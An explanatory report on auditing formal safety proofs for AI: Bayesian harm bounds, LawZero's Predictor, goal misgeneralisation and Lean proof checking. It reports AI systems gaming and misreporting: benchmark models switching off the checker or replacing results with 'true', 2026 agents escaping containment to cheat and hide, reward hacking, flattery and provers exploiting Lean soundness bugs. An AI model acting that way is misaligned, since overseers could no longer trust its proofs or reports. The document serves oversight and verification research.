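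The key assumption is that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. The guarantee still holds as this prior shrinks, but it becomes less useful. If describing the true theory takes a 1,000-bit program, and each bit halves the prior, α has to be below about 10⁻³⁰³ for δ = 1%. A system that keeps such unlikely theories would probably find one that predicts disaster for almost any action.

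The guarantee fails if the true theory has a prior of zero. Bengio and colleagues show this with a coin example, which also applies to harm. Suppose an action does harm half the time, but the system considers only two theories, equally likely at first, which put the chance at 90% and 10%. Whenever harmless outcomes outnumber harmful ones by three, the odds in favour of the 10% theory are 729 to 1. At α = 0.01, the system then drops the 90% theory and reports a bound of 10%, a fifth of the true risk. More data never makes the system settle on one theory, because the lead keeps switching between harmless and harmful outcomes.

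Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in a simulated game. An agent plays up to 25 rounds on a slot machine with ten arms, and the machine explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. The average payouts depend on ten unknown bits, so there are 1,024 possible theories, and each has the same prior probability. A guardrail rejects any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a limit.

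The results over 10,000 episodes depended strongly on α. The guardrail rejected almost every arm when α was near 0, so explosions were rare and rewards low, but it rejected few arms when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averages the theories' predictions. A limit of 10% per round was too lenient even for a guardrail that knew the true theory, since a 10% risk in each of 25 rounds gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

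With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem guarantees that the bound holds about 90% of the time at α = 0.0001, but guarantees nothing at α = 0.001. In the experiment, the bound held much more often than the theorem guaranteed at larger values of α. But at those values, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of arms with a 50% chance of exploding, and the high overall rate came from safer arms. The experiment also could not test the important assumption that the true theory is among those considered, because it was always one of the 1,024.

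Another assumption is that the data record harm correctly. A theory about harm and a theory about recorded harm fit the data equally well until the records first go wrong, after which the evidence favours the theory about recorded harm. With a small enough α, the system will probably keep both theories until then. If the theory about harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail could block the first attempt at tampering. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to calculate the probabilities for realistic theories and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in them.

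### Does training produce the agent in the theorem?

Theory most often differs from trained models in assuming that training yields an agent that maximises the stated objective. The off-switch game, Nayebi's five utilities and Holtman's safety layer all start from an agent with a given utility function. But many utility functions can score equally well on the training cases and differ everywhere else.

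Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) cites the standard example, from Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent learned to play a video game where a coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end. The 2026 paper reproduces the effect in a language model by making option A the right answer to every multiple-choice question in training. The labels are all correct, but the model learns to choose the first option regardless of what it says.

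Adding a tolerance to the theorem may not help, because Nayebi's bound depends on the largest error in the learned utility. If the coin is worth 1, the learned utility could be exactly right on every training level and wrong by 1 once the coin moves. An error that large would make the bound vacuous.

Reward gaming, or reward hacking, can occur when the reward is a poor measure of the intended goal. *The Veto Variable* cites a theorem by Skalse and colleagues, who call a proxy reward unhackable if no change of policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. They proved that if the agent can use any randomised policy, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is always hackable, unless one of the two rewards is constant. Unhackable proxies exist for some restricted sets of policies, which is a reason to give a system a narrow task.

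Both problems affect current language models. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains that fine-tuning on feedback may reward agents for appearing correct instead of completing the task. Over a long task, even a small difference between the intended and learned objectives can affect many actions before anyone notices. Grading each step helps, but the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, offers similar explanations for 2026 incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. A more familiar example is flattery, which human raters often score above the truth. The 2026 incidents are good evidence that such failures happen in leading models, but they don't show how often.

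A model's answers may not reveal what influenced them. Young (2026) gave open-weight reasoning models misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed the hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint but its answer did not.

Some researchers think training does better than theory suggests. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the former safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that models now understand human values "fairly innately" because they learn from human text. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that models inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations this way. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, cautions that the field is still on "easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet.

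Even if the optimists are right that a model with many humanlike motivations may behave well, such a model does not maximise one stated utility function, so the theorems' premise is still false. Provers can instead choose theorems that hold whatever goals the model has learned, such as those about best-of-N sampling and gates.

### LawZero's predictor

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, tries to avoid the problem by building a system with no goals to get wrong. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Predictor that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X", so that it learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. A guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it would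 raise the estimated odds of a specified harm too much.

The paper makes two "semi-formal" arguments, one for accuracy and one for safety. Its theorems and propositions follow deductively from stated definitions and requirements. But the reasons for thinking a real system would meet those requirements are partly empirical and conceptual, and Bengio and colleagues cannot yet fully formalise them. They label this material as claims, arguments and assumptions, which makes the first step of an audit much easier. The table sorts the main hypotheses.

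| Hypothesis | Argument | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The data correctly separate facts from claims | Both | Measurable, by checking samples |
| The Predictor interprets statements as people intend | Accuracy | Measurable, by testing paraphrases and contradictions |
| With enough training, its answers approach the ideal ones | Accuracy | Idealisation |
| Training never selects for effects on the world | Safety | Partly measurable, from the training code |
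| Dangerous predictors are rare, and training does not make them common | Safety | Refutable by a search, but very hard to confirm |
| Releases that are acceptable one by one are acceptable together | Safety | Needs checking for each use |

The ideal answers are those that exact Bayesian updating on the data would give. The accuracy argument assumes that the Predictor comes close to them on nearly all the questions it gets in use. One conclusion is that the Predictor will rarely be overconfident, meaning almost certain when the ideal answer is not. An overconfident answer is by definition far from the ideal one, so the proof takes only a few lines and the conclusion is little more than a special case of the assumption. The conclusion also covers only typical questions, so an attacker might find one that gets an overconfident answer.

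The safety argument groups all possible predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. Let C be the most that training can multiply this share within a band. Then at every step of training:

Pr(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

If R is 10⁻⁹ and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. With the same R and a C of 10⁹, the bound is 1, which rules out nothing. The theorem still holds, because it requires only that C be finite. The proof adds up the bands. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice, so the safety claim depends on their reasons for expecting both to be small.

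They expect R to be small because the harms they consider would take many coordinated mistakes. In one example, harm occurs only if a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot misjudges 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But a network can repeat one mistake wherever the same pattern occurs. If a single misunderstanding about vulnerable users caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be close to 1%. They acknowledge in an appendix that the estimate can fail if harmful errors tend to be ones that barely affect the loss.

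We can expect C to be small because training has no signal that favours harmful predictors. An auditor can partly check this, for example by looking at how the developer chose between saved versions of the Predictor. Choosing by accuracy after release would break this condition, since it could favour versions whose predictions come true because they influence events.

The formal version of the rule is harder to test, and it still allows some steering. In one of the paper's examples, a number goes up or down by 1 at each step, and the released predictions affect the odds. A predictor that obeys the rule cannot steer the number towards 5 from both sides, but it can steer it towards 0, because the rule excludes only preferences between outcomes that mirror each other.

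Even the ideal answers might not be safe, because the guardrail checks one release at a time and small risks can accumulate. Suppose a harm starts with a one-in-a-million probability, and each release raises its log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) by 0.01. If these increases add up, 1,000 releases raise the probability to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the total risk under the ideal answers stays acceptable.

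Readers who doubt that C is small can rely instead on a simpler result in the appendix, which doesn't use C but guarantees safety only in the limit of unlimited training. The safety case is therefore weaker without this assumption, but it doesn't fail entirely.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents that use the Predictor. The paper specifies a design but does not present a trained model, so there are no weights yet to which a qualifying proof could apply.

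### What idealised theorems are good for

A theorem that fails the audit can still have value. Every science starts with idealisations, and physicists worked out how objects fall in a vacuum long before they could calculate air resistance. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit, wants AI safety to develop as cryptography did, with precise definitions, explicit assumptions and mechanisms that people can analyse before deployment. It expects definitions and mechanisms to improve together, since a new protocol can reveal the right concept and an impossibility result can show that a problem needs restating.

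Cryptographers often rely on narrow assumptions that anyone can try to refute, such as the assumption that large numbers are hard to factor. The assumption that dangerous predictors are rare is too imprecise to test this way until someone specifies the harm, the network and the training method.

Theorems can still guide design before anyone has established their assumptions. The Bayesian bound is a good reason for a guardrail to consider the most pessimistic plausible theory as well as the average, even if the probabilities are approximate. LawZero's argument is a good reason not to select models by the effects of their predictions, whatever C turns out to be.

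Developers can also work to keep an assumption true while the system is in use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) proposes that they continue training the system during this time, which can keep its error rate below a limit. This works only where a few mistakes are acceptable, so the sketch restricts the system to AI research inside the company and assumes the environment is secure.

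Before certifying a model, the judge should ask the developer what measurement of the finished model would show that the theorem does not apply to it. If no measurement could show this, the theorem may be good advice about how to build a model, but it is not evidence that this model is safe.

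## Checking the proof itself

A claim can cover the right model and environment, rest on reasonable assumptions, and still fail because of a mistake in the derivation. Proof assistants catch nearly all such mistakes automatically, but the judge has to know which parts the software checks and which parts people still have to check.

### From a statement to a checked proof

In Lean, the user writes a statement and then a proof, usually as short commands such as "simplify this" or "treat each case separately". Lean expands the commands into a proof term, a complete record of the derivation. A comparatively small program called the kernel then checks that the term proves the statement.

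For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair: a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" is a function that takes such a pair and swaps the two parts. The kernel rejects the function unless it returns a proof of B followed by a proof of A. A long proof may have millions of steps, but the kernel checks them all by the same fixed rules.

The software that finds and expands proofs can therefore be unreliable without putting the result at risk. The trusted base is everything that still has to be correct. It includes the kernel, the compiler that builds it, the computer that runs it, the axioms (statements accepted without proof) and every definition in the theorem. A proof about compiled software also relies on a description of the processor. One tester who examined a program verified in Lean found two bugs, neither in the proved code. One was a way to disable the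 program that the specification had not ruled out. The other was in the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

### True theorems with the wrong meaning

A theorem's name has no effect on what the kernel checks. Suppose a chatbot's filter gives every reply a safety score from 0 to 100, and the software releases only replies that score 100. The developer wants to prove that released replies are harmless, but types "greater than" instead of "at least":

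```
theorem released_replies_are_harmless :
  ∀ r, score r > 100 → harmless r
```

In English, the theorem is that every reply with a score above 100 is harmless. No reply scores above 100, so the theorem is true whatever "harmless" means. Lean accepts a very short proof, but the theorem gives users no assurance about the replies they receive.

Definitions can cause the same problem. In Lean's natural numbers, subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0, so 10 − 15 = 0. If a developer measures harm in natural numbers and proves that "limit minus harm" is never negative, the theorem is true of every model, including one that does 15 units of harm when the limit is 10.

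The judge should already be asking for a concrete example that satisfies every assumption, which would expose the first mistake. Another test is to replace "harmless" with "harmful" and see whether the proof still works.

### How AI has cut the labour of proof

Formal proof used to be too expensive for most software. For example, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Yao wrote in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (May 2026) that verified code still cost so much that developers rarely used it in production.

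Tegmark's figures for vericoding, in which an AI system writes both the code and the proof, come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). Nine models had five attempts on most tasks and received the checker's error messages after each failure.

| Language | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Verus, for Rust programs | 31% | 44% |
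| Lean | 18% | 27% |

Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to automatic solvers, whereas a Lean user has to direct the proof. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that the models had learned Lean mostly from mathematics and had seen little code verification. The models were from 2025, so current ones probably do much better.

More worryingly, about 9% of the specifications in a random sample of successful solutions were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Nearly a quarter of the solutions therefore had valid proofs of something other than what the task's author intended. The researchers also had to block cheating by the models, such as switching off the checker or replacing the required result with "true".

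Much longer proofs followed in 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem over 11 days in August. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof has 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. A team at Imperial College London has funding until 2029 to produce its own computer-checked proof.

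The 11-day run used about six billion output tokens, which would cost $150,000 at an illustrative price of $25 per million. Upkeep adds to this cost. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, moving the proof to a newer version of Lean changed 26% of the theorem files, and 19% needed individual repair. A developer who updates a model every few months would have to pay for similar repairs to its safety proof.

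Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports an even longer proof, of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, along with many minor ones. The worst was in an argument for a result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues worked around it in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Errors like these can go unnoticed for decades in famous mathematics, so a judge should not rely on a new safety proof that only people have checked.

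In the third project, Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in proofs totaling 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026). The specifications came from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of varied inputs and watch for crashes. The proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes, but only for 239 test programs and a mathematical model of one kind of processor and operating system (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). A library that meets this standard could still give wrong answers.

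A safety proof of a hundred million lines is therefore feasible, if one exists and an AI system can find it. For Fermat and the classification, the agents had human proofs to follow. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the Imperial College project, says we learn nothing about mathematics from the Fermat result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. When a bug in the libraries made the property false, Claude could repair it. Nobody has proved that a leading model is safe, and repairing trained weights is much harder than repairing code. Case-by-case checks are still infeasible, because a proof with one line for each ten-token prompt would be more than 10³⁸ times as long as all the library proofs combined.

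### Why the specification is still the hard part

AI can also help write specifications. ScienceToStartup, a site that summarises research, describes a May 2026 study in which Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a Lean benchmark. Under the benchmark's own scoring, 81.3% passed, even counting only the portion of the benchmark that was correct. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, software generated the specifications for translating 1,276 statements from a textbook into Lean, and AI systems produced verified translations of 97% of the statements.

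These methods work because an existing description, test or program indicates what the right answer is. A developer can turn "this test program must not crash" into a theorem, but has no comparable starting point for "this advice must not do harm".

The statement of Fermat's theorem is also unusually hard to get wrong. It fits on one line and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a badly chosen definition in the middle of the proof cannot weaken the conclusion. Claude noticed that one intermediate statement was true for some values only because nothing satisfied its hypothesis, but this did not affect the final result. The statement of a safety theorem, by contrast, includes definitions of the model, the environment and harm. A mistake in any of these changes what the theorem means, and the kernel will not detect it.

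### Errors in Lean itself

A soundness bug is an error that lets a proof assistant accept an invalid proof. If an attacker can use it to prove a contradiction, they can prove anything, just as they could from contradictory assumptions.

Lean's developers released fixes for two such bugs within a week in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first while searching for errors with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean 4.32.1 (2026) fixed it on July 22. An attacker could exploit it only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel. The recommended way of checking untrusted proofs was safe from it.

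The second was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar's proof exploited a gap in the kernel's checks and did not refute the conjecture.

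Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction on July 28. Lean's developers say they had a fix an hour after the report (quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). According to the notes to Lean 4.32.2 (2026), the bug worked even against the recommended checking method. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar's proof also exploited a different error in nanoda, so both Lean and nanoda accepted it. Both Claude and people who read the proof could tell that it was a cheat.

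Errors outside the kernel can mislead people too. In September, the security company Trail of Bits got Lean to display a tiny, nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces this to an error in a function that handles text. The error affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have also had soundness bugs.

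A mathematician is very unlikely to trigger one of these bugs by accident. The risk is greater with AI provers, because developers may train them by rewarding any proof that Lean accepts. Training then rewards a model for exploiting a bug as much as for finding a real proof. This weakens the argument that people can safely accept a proof from an AI system they do not trust.

### Defences against false proofs

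Comparator, the recommended tool for untrusted proofs, starts from a file the judge trusts, which contains the statement to prove. It processes the submitted proof in isolation, exports it as plain data, and checks that it proves exactly that statement using only permitted axioms. The kernel then checks the exported proof. This stops a prover from changing the statement or adding an axiom unnoticed, but not from submitting a proof that exploits the kernel.

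Checking a proof with several independent kernels makes a false proof easier to catch, because one that exploits a bug in one kernel will often fail in another. Lean's later release notes describe bugs that could get past comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda. Kumar showed that one proof can defeat two checkers, but for each additional kernel, an attacker must find another bug and make all the exploits work together.

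A stronger defence is a verified kernel, which has been proved to follow the rules of the logic. Mario Carneiro and others are building one called lean4lean, although parts of the verification are unfinished. Lean also lacks a complete mathematical description of its rules, so to some extent a valid proof is whatever the kernel accepts. The proof for lean4lean is itself written in Lean, so a serious bug in Lean could undermine that proof. Kumar co-wrote a verified checker called Candle, which his company uses.

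### A $256 bet

Two practitioners, Max and Thomas, disagree about whether these defences will hold. Max has bet Thomas $256 that a flawed AI-generated proof will get past both comparator and expert readers within a year. A subtly misstated theorem would count, as would a proof that exploits a bug.

Max, who has about eight years of experience with formal methods and also works in security, argues that AI companies have strong financial reasons to train models on theorem proving, and that such training regularly produces models that cheat. OpenAI has reported several soundness bugs to Lean's developers, and Max wonders whether its models found some of them by gaming their training. Max expects that people will struggle to spot well-hidden tricks, since even human-written code can be very hard to read.

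Thomas writes and reviews code that extends Lean. He too expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks the Lean community will catch any false proof quickly. Programmers can examine a suspicious proof in many ways, and an exploit that survives one test tends to fail another. For example, the key definition in the Collatz trick produces an error if someone re-enters it as ordinary Lean code. The exported proof is also inert data, so people can study it safely. He worries most about a small trick inside an enormous proof, and admits that he has thought less about misstated theorems.

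They made the bet after the Collatz episode, so Thomas cannot win before late July 2027. His case seems stronger for a famous conjecture, where experts know the statement and would examine a surprising proof closely. A safety theorem would have a long, unfamiliar statement, and fewer people could tell whether it was wrong, so Max's side of the bet is the better guide there.

### A checking procedure

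The judge should work through these steps in order, because the later ones are wasted effort if the proof is of the wrong theorem.

1. Read the formal statement. Someone who has not seen the developer's summary should translate it into English, and the judge should compare the two. Ideally, the judge approved the statement before the prover started work.
2. Trace every definition down to the standard library, and test each one on examples. Known harmful replies should count as harmful, and realistic cases should satisfy the hypotheses. Calculation is better than argument here. In the Fermat project, one Claude agent approved a false lemma, and another found the counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about.
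3. List the axioms. Lean can print every axiom that a theorem depends on, and most mathematics needs only three standard ones. In a 2019 talk, van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, stated the classification of finite simple groups in Lean with an extra axiom that proves any statement at all. This was an open and sensible way to leave out proofs, but a safety proof with such an axiom would be worthless.
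4. Rebuild the whole proof from source and check it with a second kernel, using the latest versions of both.
5. Have outside experts review the specification, including whether it describes the model that customers use.

The Fermat project illustrates steps 3 and 4. The agents' platform checked each theorem separately and assumed that any other theorems used in its proof were true. Anthropic therefore rebuilt everything as one project and set the build to fail if the proof used any unproved placeholder or non-standard axiom. The team then ran comparator and nanoda on the released files. One full build takes nearly six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 gigabytes of memory.

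Anyone with the files and a large enough computer can do steps 3 and 4. For a closed model, that person might be an evaluator embedded in the company. The other steps require judgment, so a panel would be better than one person. It should include a Lean programmer, an engineer who knows the deployed system, and specialists in the harms the theorem is supposed to rule out. At least one member's job should be to find a system that satisfies the specification but is still dangerous. The developer should not choose the panel, and nobody's pay should depend on the verdict.

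A government standards body or a safety institute could appoint such a panel and publish the statements it accepts. Comparator could check Fermat's theorem against a definition that mathematicians had already agreed on. Harmlessness and corrigibility have no agreed definitions, so the panel would have to write them before it could judge a proof.
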